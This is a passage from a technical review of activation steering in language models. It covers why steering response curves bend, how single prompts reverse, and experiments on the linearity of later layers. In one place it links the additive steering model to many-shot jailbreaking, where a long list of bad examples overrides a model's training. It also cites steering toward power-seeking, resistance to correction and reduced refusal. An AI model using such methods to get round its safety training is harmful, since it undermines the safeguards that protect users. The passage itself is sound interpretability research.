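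All of these methods typically gave preference curves with the same three parts. In the linear region, at small strengths of either sign, preference log-odds change approximately linearly with strength. The trend then changes noticeably in the transitional region. In the convergence region, the curve flattens and stays roughly constant.

Utility log-odds stay close to their maximum in a narrow band around zero, decline gradually on both sides, and then level off. In some cases, a slight edit in either direction raised utility above that of the unedited model.

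Xu and colleagues show the bends in plots but do not state at what strength they begin. A single number would mean little, because the trained vectors and weight updates differ in size.

### The validity-decay curve

To explain the bend, the researchers start from the idea of an activation manifold. They assume that ordinary inputs produce activations in or near a region of low dimension, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from that region. They call this reliability validity, and model its decline as

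D(α) = [1 + (α − α₀)² / L]^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the line of edited activations meets the region, L sets how far the edit can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative strengths each have their own three values, because steering often works better in one direction than in the other. The two log-odds are then

preference log-odds = (sα + c) · D(α) + b

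utility log-odds = u · D(α) + b′

where s is the slope, c and u are what the prompt contributes without steering, and b and b′ are what remains once validity has gone. The researchers fit D separately for the two scores. Utility has no term that grows with α, because they assume that the steering vector is at right angles to whatever direction represents utility.

While D is close to 1, preference follows a straight line with slope s. The line bends as the distance from α₀ approaches √L. The table shows an example with s = 1, L = 25 and all other constants at zero.

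| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Preference log-odds, p = ½ | 0 | 0.98 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Preference log-odds, p = 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

With p = ½, the log-odds level off at 5. With p = 1, they peak at 2.5 and then fall back towards b, which is zero here. The same formula can therefore produce a flat end both for an edit that keeps its full effect and for one that loses it entirely.

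The case p = ½ has another interpretation. If α₀ and b are zero, the formula gives exactly the curve A · cos θ + B · sin θ that normalisation produces when the steering vector is at right angles to the activation. The square root of L is then the strength at which the edit is as long as the activation. Rescaling alone would produce this curve, without a manifold or any loss of validity, so a good fit to the formula can't show whether the bend comes from rescaling or from a loss of validity.

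The fits are very good. R², the share of a curve's variation that a fit reproduces, was between 0.94 and 0.99 for preference and either 0.98 or 0.99 for utility, for every method in both models, when averaged over the three datasets. The lowest value for any single preference curve was 0.83. However, the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, three for the line and three for the decay on each side, which is enough to fit many smooth curves with a bend at each end.

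Xu and colleagues also ran a harder test by fitting the curve to training examples and applying it unchanged to new ones. For steering vectors, R² on preference ranged from −0.14 to 0.99, and on AxBench from 0.65 to 0.80. A negative R² means the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the average. Direct weight updates did much worse on AxBench, where R² was negative in all four cases and as low as −12. But R² for these updates was at least 0.95 when the researchers fitted new curves to the same AxBench test examples, which suggests that the curve's shape holds on new examples even though the fitted constants often don't apply to them.

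### Why scaled fine-tuning bends too

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it may seem odd that it gives the same curves as an added vector. The reason is visible in a single linear layer, which turns an input h into Wh + b. Fine-tuning produces changes ΔW and Δb. If we multiply both by a strength α, the output becomes

(W + αΔW)h + (b + αΔb)

which differs from the original output by α(ΔWh + Δb). The bracket does not contain α. For a given input, a larger α therefore moves the layer's output further along a fixed line, just as it does with a steering vector. LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning, builds ΔW from two small matrices, which doesn't affect the argument. Anything that bends the response to a long vector, such as normalisation or validity decay, will also bend the response to a scaled-up weight update.

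A steering vector points the same way for every input, whereas ΔWh changes with h. Xu and colleagues suggest that this dependence on h makes weight updates more sensitive to the examples used, which would explain why their curves transferred poorly.

*LARA* (2026) reports a related effect with small trained modules that add corrections to the residual stream. With modules at six layers, perplexity on text like the training data rose from 1.71 at the trained strength to 219 at three times that strength. With a single module in a middle layer, perplexity was slightly higher at the trained strength, 1.96, but rose gradually beyond it. According to the paper, perplexity rises faster with six modules because overshoots at several layers compound.

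### Steering as a change of prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain the straight stretch with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is deciding whether to answer as a psychopath would. In Bayesian terms,

log-odds after reading the prompt = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how plausible the persona is before the model reads anything. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the persona explains the prompt than its absence does.

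The derivation has three steps. First, the activation h is a weighted sum of concept vectors d₁, d₂ and so on, all at right angles to one another. Second, the model's log-odds for the first concept are a linear function of the activation, d₁·h + b. Third, steering replaces h with h + αd₁, so the log-odds become

d₁·h + b + α‖d₁‖²

The added term is a constant times α and does not depend on h, so steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt. A change in prior odds would have the same effect, since a prior doesn't depend on the prompt either.

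The argument depends mostly on the second step, which assumes, at a middle layer, the kind of linear relation that Park and colleagues derived only for the last step of the computation. The argument shows what follows if a deep network behaves this way, but not why it should. The word "prior" is also optional, because one extra piece of evidence of fixed weight would add the same constant to the log-odds.

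### Strength and examples add up

Another way to induce a persona is to fill the prompt with earlier questions and the answers that the persona would give. Each example adds evidence, though with diminishing returns. Bigelow and colleagues model the contribution of N examples as γN^k, with k below 1, and add it to the effect of steering:

log-odds = aα + b + γN^k

The next table shows the probability of a persona-like answer for made-up constants (a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and k = ½).

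| Examples in the prompt | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The edit adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so it changes the probability most when the probability is near 50%. Increasing the strength from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 88% with 16 examples, but barely changes it with none or with 64.

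The model's behaviour switches where the log-odds cross zero, which happens at

N* = [−(aα + b) / γ]^(1/k)

In the example, N* is 16 without steering, about 7 at strength 1 and about 2 at strength 2. Bigelow and colleagues warn that near this boundary, a small increase in either control can suddenly and dramatically change what the model does. They link this risk to many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker overcomes a model's training with a long list of bad examples.

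### How well the additive model predicts

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, edited at layer 12, and five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the researchers asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements, and it answered "Yes" or "No". The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements. The researchers combined 33 edit strengths between −10 and 10 with 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts for each combination.

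They fitted the four constants to most of the strengths and predicted the results for the rest. Predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 over the five personas, and the correlation for the switching point N* was 0.97. For Gemma-2-9B, both correlations were 0.97. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.91 for N*. In Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples, the correlation for probabilities was 0.98.

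In tests other than those on unwelcome personas, the correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.96 when the model had to learn deliberately scrambled sentiment labels, and 0.87 for traits it already tends to express, such as an interest in science. Steering failed in some other models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, where it had no clear effect on behaviour.

This fit uses only four constants, so it is stronger evidence for a straight stretch than a good fit with nine would be. The test was still fairly easy. The researchers held out three neighbouring strengths at a time, and strengths between −1 and 1 were only 0.1 apart, so most predictions filled a small gap between known results. They also found that the model describes averages better than raw data, and single prompts can respond quite differently from the average.

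### Where the rising range ends

Bigelow and colleagues report numerical ranges, which *Why Steering Works* shows only in plots. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a persona-like answer changed roughly linearly between steering strengths of −1 and 1. For psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, it followed the full S-curve, which is a straight line in log-odds, between −3 and 3. For the two nihilistic personas, it did so only between −1.5 and 1.5.

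At larger strengths the probability fell back towards 50%, even with very long lists of examples in the prompt. The strength at which this happened varied between datasets and was highest for narcissism. But narcissism responded least to small edits and needed more examples before the behaviour switched. The researchers suggest that the data carry a weaker signal for this persona, so an edit of a given strength changes the model's behaviour less.

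An edited model can fall to 50% while still answering confidently, because it gets this score whenever its answer no longer depends on the question. For example, if a very strong edit makes the model answer "Yes" to everything, it matches the persona only on the half of the statements where the persona's answer is "Yes". We expect the answer to stop depending on the question at very large strengths, because normalisation then makes the output depend on the steering vector alone.

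Full-text answers, such as those from AxBench, have no such balance between "Yes" and "No", so if the prompt stops affecting them, preference log-odds could settle at any level. This may be why the curve flattens at chance in one study and at a different level in another.

### Choosing a strength from the curve

Researchers often use these curves to choose a steering strength for other experiments. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on six behaviours, including power-seeking and resistance to correction. They measured the average difference in logits between two answers at evenly spaced strengths from −2 to 2. For each model and behaviour, they then chose the largest strength at which the curve was still rising. They judged this range wide enough because performance degraded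 beyond it.

Their α multiplies the difference of means, as it does for Bigelow and colleagues, so the two sets of numbers are roughly comparable. Together they suggest that the rising range often ends at 1.5 to 3 times the average gap between texts with and without the behaviour. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested far beyond this range.

A curve can keep rising after it stops being straight, so the largest strength that still raises the score can lie well past the bend, where each extra unit of strength adds little. A strength value also applies only to the vector it was measured with. When Anderson and colleagues swapped the labels on some of the training pairs, the vector became much shorter but hardly changed direction. With 30% of pairs swapped, we would expect the vector to shrink to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of its original length, so strength 2 would then have the effect that strength 0.8 had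 before.

Other studies reduce the curve to one number. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the slope of the best-fit line through the average logit difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the same slope, over strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If a curve bends inside the chosen interval, a low slope can mean either a weak response or a strong one that saturates early.

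A high R² for a straight-line fit is weak evidence against flattening in a response curve. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the response curves for all five moral foundations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed a linearity test that required an R² of at least 0.90. The function tanh α, where α is the edit strength, would also pass. A straight line fits it with an R² of 0.96 at nine evenly spaced strengths from −2 to 2, although its slope is 93% lower at strength 2 than at 0.

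### From two answers to free text

Fixed answers give the clearest evidence that a linear range exists, but the slope depends partly on the question format. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) steers models towards judging an answer correct. When the models replied with "Yes" or "No", one unit of steering strength raised the logit difference by 2.39. When they replied with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, the same edit raised it by 1.30, and with the letters swapped, by only 0.46. At nine tenths of the models' depth, the slope for the swapped letters became slightly negative.

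Even a large shift in log-odds may change few decisions. In the "Yes" or "No" version, going from strength −1 to 1 moved the logit difference by nearly 5, but the share of "correct" verdicts rose by only 9.3 percentage points. Presumably, the model favoured one answer too strongly in most cases for the edit to change its verdict. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on their psychopathy questions. Their formula fitted the log-odds under difference-of-means steering with an R² of 0.97 in Gemma and 0.98 in Qwen, but in their performance test, this kind of vector raised accuracy from 50% to only 53% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen.

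Free text differs in a more basic way, because the steered model continues from its own words and one odd token can lead to another. When researchers score a prepared answer, the model always continues from fluent words that someone else chose, so the measurement can't show when the model's own writing would become incoherent.

Anderson and colleagues turned their two-answer questions into open ones and had a language model judge the replies. The judge's scores correlated with the logit differences but were noisier. Raj found larger discrepancies between two-answer and open-answer results. Raj used two-answer probabilities to choose strengths between −2 and 2, while limiting the loss on three capability tests. A language model then rated free answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, and Raj averaged the ratings over four models.

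| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy moved in the intended direction under both positive and negative steering. Refusal fell under negative steering but did not rise under positive steering, and hallucination increased under both. Raj compared 288 sets of three answers, one for each column of the table, and in 12 sets at least one answer was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 at steering strengths past the capability limits. Seven involved negative refusal steering and five involved positive hallucination steering.

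## Prompts on which the same edit fails or reverses

Most published steering curves are averages over many prompts. An average can rise smoothly even when the same edit, at the same modest strength, does almost nothing on some prompts and pushes the model away from the intended behaviour on others. In tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of questions. This variation helps explain why the additive formula of Bigelow and colleagues fits averages better than single prompts.

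### What an average conceals

Suppose each unit of edit strength raises the log-odds of the intended answer by 1 on 70% of prompts and lowers them by 0.5 on the other 30%. The mean slope is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = +0.55. The table assumes every prompt starts at log-odds of −1.

| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, 70% of prompts | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Log-odds, 30% of prompts | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
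| Average log-odds | −1 | −0.45 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Average probability | 27% | 40% | 55% | 64% |

The average log-odds form a perfect straight line, which hides the reversals. The average probability also rises, but it levels off at 70% because the edit never works on the second group. A plateau in the average probability can therefore come from the mix of prompts, even if the response to the edit never weakens on any of them.

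Reversals can occur even for tiny edits. For each prompt, let g be the gradient of the log-odds. It points in the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the log-odds fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. A small edit then changes the log-odds by

α × (v · g)

The steering vector v is fixed, but the gradient g varies from prompt to prompt. If the angle between them is more than 90°, v · g is negative and the edit has the opposite of its intended effect, starting from the smallest strength. The average effect over prompts is α × (v · average g), which is linear in α however much the individual gradients differ.

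If the edit came after the final normalisation, g would be the difference between the stored vectors of the two answer words, so it would be the same for every prompt with those answers in the same roles. If g differs between prompts with the same two answer words, the difference must come from normalisation, the layers between the edit and the output, or a change in which word counts as the intended answer.

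### Slopes for single prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to analyse this variation prompt by prompt, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. For each two-answer question, they measured the logit of the intended answer minus that of the other answer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called its slope "steerability". A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength adds about 2 to the log-odds of the intended answer. They called questions with a negative slope "anti-steerable".

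The study covered 40 datasets, mostly sets of 1,000 model-written questions about personality, politics, ethics and AI risk. The researchers built a difference-of-means vector from 40% of each dataset, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the rest. They edited activations only at the last token, at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 of Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and each had some questions with negative, or reversed, slopes. In several datasets, almost half the questions did. For questions about accepting a new, equally harmless goal, the slopes clustered around one high value. For questions about preferring immediate rewards, they formed two clusters, and in some datasets with two clusters, one was below zero.

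The answer format explains part of this variation. The options were labelled A and B, and in many datasets the answers were "Yes" and "No". The researchers had balanced both in the training data, so the vector should not have favoured any of them, but the slopes still depended on which letter or word marked the intended answer. Suppose, for example, that each unit of strength adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the behaviour and 0.8 to those of "Yes". The slope is then 1.1 on questions where "Yes" is the intended answer and −0.5 on questions where "No" is. If the two are equally common, the edit has the reverse effect on half the questions, even though the mean slope is +0.3.

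The favoured letter differed between datasets, and much of the variation often remained after the researchers accounted for letters and words. Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for one letter doesn't help either, because that preference shifts the starting point, not the slope.

A badly chosen layer doesn't seem to be the cause, since a new search on the worst datasets nearly always found the same best layer. The average slope depended mostly on the dataset. Its rank correlation was 0.77 between the two main models and 0.75 to 0.93 across all pairs of four models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. Much the same behaviours were therefore hard to steer in larger models, though these correlations don't show whether the same questions reverse in each model.

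Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering usually worked well on the same datasets with and without the instructions, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, the vectors worked less well with the instructions, and they tended to transfer worse the more the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do, or to move a vector from chat to an agent.

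### What predicts success

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training data that distinguish behaviours that steer well from those that don't. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the same behaviours, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. They counted a question as reversed if an edit of strength 1 lowered the logit difference.

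The vectors came from seven types of training prompt, which used different combinations of an already filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Every type raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly best. The effect reversed on about a third of questions overall, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two measurements on the training activations predicted how well steering worked. The first was how closely the training pairs agreed with the steering vector. For each pair, the researchers subtracted one activation from the other and computed the cosine between this difference and the steering vector, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Across the 36 behaviours, those with a higher average cosine tended to have a higher mean steering effect (rank correlation 0.76) and a smaller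 share of reversed questions (rank correlation −0.78).

The second measurement is separation, the gap between the two class averages along the steering direction divided by the spread within each class. Greater separation was also associated with larger effects and fewer reversals. Separation and agreement had a correlation of 0.71, so they provide partly overlapping evidence.

Even for the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences agreed only modestly in direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis on the same experiments, reports that they were about twice as long as the steering vector, which is their average. For the least steerable behaviours, they were more than four times as long. The average is shorter because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. If all the differences for a behaviour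 were equally long, these ratios would mean that their average cosine with the steering vector was about ½ for the most steerable behaviours and below ¼ for the least, corresponding to angles of about 60° and more than 75°.

This cancellation may also explain some of the correlation with effect size. It shortens the steering vector, so an edit of strength 1 is smaller and should have less effect even if its direction is equally good. The correlation with reversals is harder to explain this way, because shortening a small edit doesn't change the sign of its effect.

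The thesis also reports that trained classifiers separated the two classes with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that steered badly. This is weak evidence about the model, because the classifiers had only 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. With so few points in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, including random ones.

It isn't clear how well these predictors work for other models and tasks. Braun's results are correlations from one older model answering multiple-choice questions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* cites a 2025 study by Bas and Novak as evidence that separation does not consistently match steering outcomes in other settings.

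Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions when they came from different prompt types, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. A behaviour that steered well with one prompt type still tended to steer well with the others, and many of the correlations between types were above 0.8. For single questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. Whether a question reverses therefore seems to depend partly on which of the behaviour's vectors is used, a factor the predictors do not capture.

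### Wrong direction or wrong strength

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists several possible reasons for uneven results:

- The vector may also change other concepts that overlap with the intended one.
- It may push activations outside the region that ordinary text produces.
- The direction that represents a behaviour may change with the context.
- A single fixed vector may be too simple for the behaviour.
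- The strength that a prompt needs may differ from one prompt to the next.

Braun concludes that the main problem is direction, not strength. The directions of the training differences agreed much less for behaviours that steered badly than for those that steered well, while their lengths varied by about the same proportion in both groups.

That is reasonable evidence about why some behaviours steer better than others, but prompts may still need edits of different strengths. The strength a new prompt needs depends on its starting log-odds and slope, not on the length of a training difference. If the slope is 1, the answer changes just above strength 1 for a prompt that starts at −1, and just above strength 4 for one that starts at −4. Adapting the strength to each prompt could allow for such differences, but any positive strength lowers the log-odds when the slope is negative.

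### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (ICML 2026) explains geometrically why outcomes differ between prompts. It keeps the idea that concepts are directions but drops the assumption that independent concepts can always be at right angles. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some must overlap, and changing one will disturb others.

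For any one prompt, the central axis is the line from the activation that leads to the model's ordinary answer to one that would lead to a fluent answer with the target concept. Moving along this axis is the ideal edit for that prompt. A steering vector averaged over other prompts will usually point somewhat to one side, so it pushes the activation sideways as well as along the axis. The hypothesis describes the sideways push within a plane at right angles to the axis.

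The direction of the sideways push determines whether it helps. In a sensitive sector of the plane, the target concept contributes more to the push than all other concepts combined, so the concept appears at a lower edit strength. In a non-sensitive sector, the other concepts contribute more and delay or suppress the target concept. The axis and the sectors differ between prompts, so the same vector can land in a sensitive sector for one prompt and a non-sensitive sector for another.

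The paper also proves that the axis and the steering vector are not enough to determine the sector. For example, suppose that in two dimensions the axis points right and is the sum of two concepts, one pointing up and to the right and the other down and to the right, so that their vertical parts cancel. An extra push upwards helps if the first concept is the target, but favours its competitor if the second is. The axis is the same in both cases, so we can't use it alone to tell them apart.

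To look for this structure, the researchers trained vectors on single prompts to make a chosen target answer more likely, under 20 limits on length. They took the main direction of variation among these vectors as the axis and the next two directions as the plane. They then added edits from all around the axis and measured the loss, which is lower when the target answer is more likely. In their main example, moving along the axis lowered the loss when the edit was offset in the best sideways direction, and raised it overall when the offset was in the worst. The good and bad sectors stayed in roughly the same place along the axis.

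In slides from *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) shows the effect by steering the answer to a request for crossword help towards C and C++ syntax. At the tenth of 20 steps, the answer from the best sector explained data types, while the one from the worst sector gave only a generic introduction.

However, finding a good side opposite a bad side is only weak evidence for this theory. Any smooth loss is roughly linear over a small enough disc, so unless it is flat there, one side will have lower loss than the centre and the opposite side will have higher loss. The gradient g would produce this pattern whether or not concepts overlap.

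The larger tests used 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B chat models, at two layers each. In one test, the researchers gradually removed the part of the steering vector at right angles to each prompt's own difference vector. When they left more of that part in, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but so did the breakdown in the text. This fits the hypothesis, but removing part of a vector also shortens it, and a shorter vector should need a higher strength to produce either effect.

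In another test, they checked whether prompts with similar difference vectors needed similar edit strengths before the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. The hypothesis predicts this result, but random variation in the generated text or in the judge model's ratings would also produce it. The tests support the claim that similarity along the axis is a poor predictor of how a single prompt responds, but they are weaker evidence that hidden sectors are the reason.

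### Reversed from the start or past the peak

A negative slope at small strengths is a different problem from an effect that rises and then falls as the edit becomes too strong. The table gives the change in log-odds for two made-up prompts, one following −0.5α and the other α − α²/4.

| Steering strength | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed from the start | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
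| Rises, then falls | −1.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

The two prompts look identical at strength 6 but need different fixes. A weaker edit restores the intended effect on the second prompt but only reduces the harm on the first, which needs a negative strength or a different vector to produce the intended effect.

The reversals in these studies are probably mostly of the first kind, because the edits were mild. When Tan and colleagues narrowed their range of strengths from ±1.5 to ±0.5, the overall pattern of slopes barely changed. However, the typical error of their fitted lines was often larger than the slope, so many single-prompt curves were not straight. A negative fitted slope can therefore come from a curve that bends within the range. Braun and colleagues compared only strengths 0 and 1, so their results can't distinguish a prompt that reversed immediately from one that peaked at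 0.3. Telling the two apart requires testing each prompt at several small strengths of both signs.

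## Experiments that perturb activations and watch later layers

A small edit changes the log-odds by its strength times a slope, which combines the effects of all the later layers. To see how those layers produce the slope, researchers change an activation partway through a model and record how later activations or the final scores respond. Some find that layers respond almost linearly. Others find that a model hardly responds to small changes and then switches abruptly to a different output. These findings differ mostly because the experiments use different edits and measure their effects over different numbers of layers.

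### The first-order approximation and its error

Let F stand for all the layers between the edit and the point of measurement, h for the activation and δ = αv for the edit. If F is smooth, then

F(h + δ) = F(h) + Jδ + r(δ)

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, holds the slopes at h. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input rises. The term Jδ doubles when the strength doubles, so it is the linear part of the response, and r(δ) is whatever the straight line misses. If the slopes change by at most L per unit of distance from h, then

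‖r(δ)‖ ≤ ½ L ‖δ‖²

where ‖·‖ means length. Doubling the edit quadruples the largest possible error, and doubles it as a share of the linear effect. Suppose J leaves the length of the edit unchanged and L is 0.2. The error is then at most 10% of the linear effect for an edit of length 1, 20% for length 2 and 40% for length 4.

Almost any smooth function has such a bound, so we need to know how large L is in a real language model, or at least how much the slopes vary.

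### One layer at a time

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) treats a model's layers as successive time steps and applies the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool from control engineering. The regulator finds corrections that keep a linear system near a target while keeping the corrections themselves small. It needs a Jacobian for every layer. Computing new Jacobians for every token would be slow, so the researchers compute them once, at the average activation of a set of example texts, and reuse them. This works only if a layer's Jacobian is similar from one text to another.

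To check, they computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them in pairs. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 by how much the output directions most amplified by one Jacobian overlap with those most amplified by the other. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about a single concept, it varied less across layers and was around 0.5 in the middle. Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B showed similar patterns.

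These scores are good evidence that a layer does not behave completely differently on each text, but weaker evidence that a steering vector will have similar effects across texts. Agreement is lowest in the middle layers, where most steering happens. The score also does not measure the input side of the Jacobian. If a layer amplified one input direction on the first text and a different one on the second, but mapped both to the same outputs, the score would be 1, but a steering vector would have a strong effect on one text and possibly none on the other.

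The same paper bounds how errors build up over layers. Each layer adds a remainder of at most ½L‖δ‖², which later layers shrink or magnify. The total deviation is the sum of these contributions plus what remains of the initial deviation. The researchers estimated L for each layer as the largest value they saw in sampled runs. In ten runs on Gemma 2 2B, the measured deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. Because L came from the same kind of run, this mostly confirms that the errors add up as the theorem describes. On unusual inputs, such as Japanese text under a controller built around computer code, the linear approximation got worse and the bound became looser, though the actual deviation stayed stable.

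The controller also works as a steering method. In Gemma 2 2B, it cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.2%, while perplexity rose from 9.0 to 12.3. However, it measures the activation again at every layer and corrects for any error so far, and this kind of feedback can succeed even with a rough model of the system. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) relies on linearity even less. It uses the first-order approximation only to help choose which parts of the model to edit and how strongly, then checks on the full model whether the edit meets its target.

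Part of a single layer's linearity comes from the architecture. A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the edit passes through unchanged and only the resulting change in the layer's output can be nonlinear. Over many layers, these changes can add up to a total effect that is far from linear.

### Small linear models of a whole network

In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) tested linearity through the full depth of GPT-2 models. They kept every token fixed except the last and replaced the layers with a linear model that tracks 32 numbers per layer. For each layer, this model predicts how much a push along a concept direction will change the concept's final score. They compared these predictions with the effects of the same pushes in the real network on ten tasks, such as sentiment and toxicity. The table gives the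 average correlation between the predicted and measured layer-by-layer effects.

| Model | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.995 |
| Ordinary correlation | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.997 |

The fit improves with model size, though not on every task, and all three models belong to one old family. Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that larger models have more stable slopes, but say that their results don't prove this.

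The pushes were very small, with a length of 0.1 in the main experiments and between 0.01 and 0.5 in a wider sweep, where agreement stayed high over a broad range. GPT-2's activations are probably hundreds of times longer. The measure would also miss much of any curvature, because it subtracts the score after a push of −ε from the score after a push of +ε and divides by 2ε, which cancels any term in ε². The experiment therefore shows that the slope at each layer is easy to predict, but not how far the response stays linear.

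In another test, with larger effects, the researchers spread an edit over all layers in proportion to the predicted slopes, then searched in the real network for the smallest overall strength that shifted the concept score by a set amount. Editing every layer uniformly generally took more energy (the sum of the squared strengths), often two to five times as much. The small model had correctly predicted where to edit, but the researchers still needed the full network to find the required strength.

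### Single neurons

An earlier study shows the same dependence on small edits. A neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's value, so changing that value is a steering edit along that vector. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) raised or lowered the values of randomly chosen neurons by up to 10, one at a time. They recorded the probability of the correct answer to factual questions in seven models, from BERT to Llama 2 70B.

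Zhao and colleagues counted a neuron as linear if shifts between −2 and 2 had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the change in probability. Between 92% and 97% of neurons met this threshold in six of the models, but only 65% did in Qwen 2.5 7B. The fit weakened as the shifts grew and as more neurons were shifted together, although the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons, each shifted by up to 0.5. They explain these results with the first-order approximation.

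That explanation fits, but the test is lenient. A correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an R² of 0.90, which even a visibly flattening curve such as tanh α can reach. A single neuron also has little influence on a large model, so shifting it by 2 may have almost no effect, whereas a steering vector changes every entry of the activation at once.

### Plateaus between two prompts

The second group of experiments makes much larger changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer, calling it A for one prompt and B for the other. They then ran the model with

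A + α(B − A)

in place of A, for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original position.

For three such pairs in Qwen2 0.5B, the output stayed almost still, jumped near the middle, and then stayed almost still again, whereas a linear model would give a straight line. The flat parts are called plateaus. For pairs with nearly the same meaning, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the line was close to straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activations fall into stable regions that roughly match differences in meaning, and that the straight lines come from pairs within one region.

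The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump grew steeper with model size and with training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so models must learn the plateaus during training. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

The regions are also far larger than the pieces into which individual units divide the space. On the way from one prompt to another, the output typically jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's feed-forward network changed sign, so most of these sign changes evidently have little effect on the output.

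### Many slight bends make a jump

In GPT-2 Large, plateaus form gradually as each layer flattens them and sharpens the boundary between them. The number of layers between the edit and the measurement matters most, although early layers sharpen the boundary more than late ones.

The feed-forward networks produce the plateaus. Holding their outputs at their average over the path from A to B removes the plateaus completely, while doing the same to the attention outputs changes the curves only slightly. The attention result is more informative, because holding the feed-forward outputs constant removes much of the model's nonlinearity and would straighten most curves. Attention also has nonlinear steps and could have produced plateaus, but in this model it evidently isn't needed to produce them.

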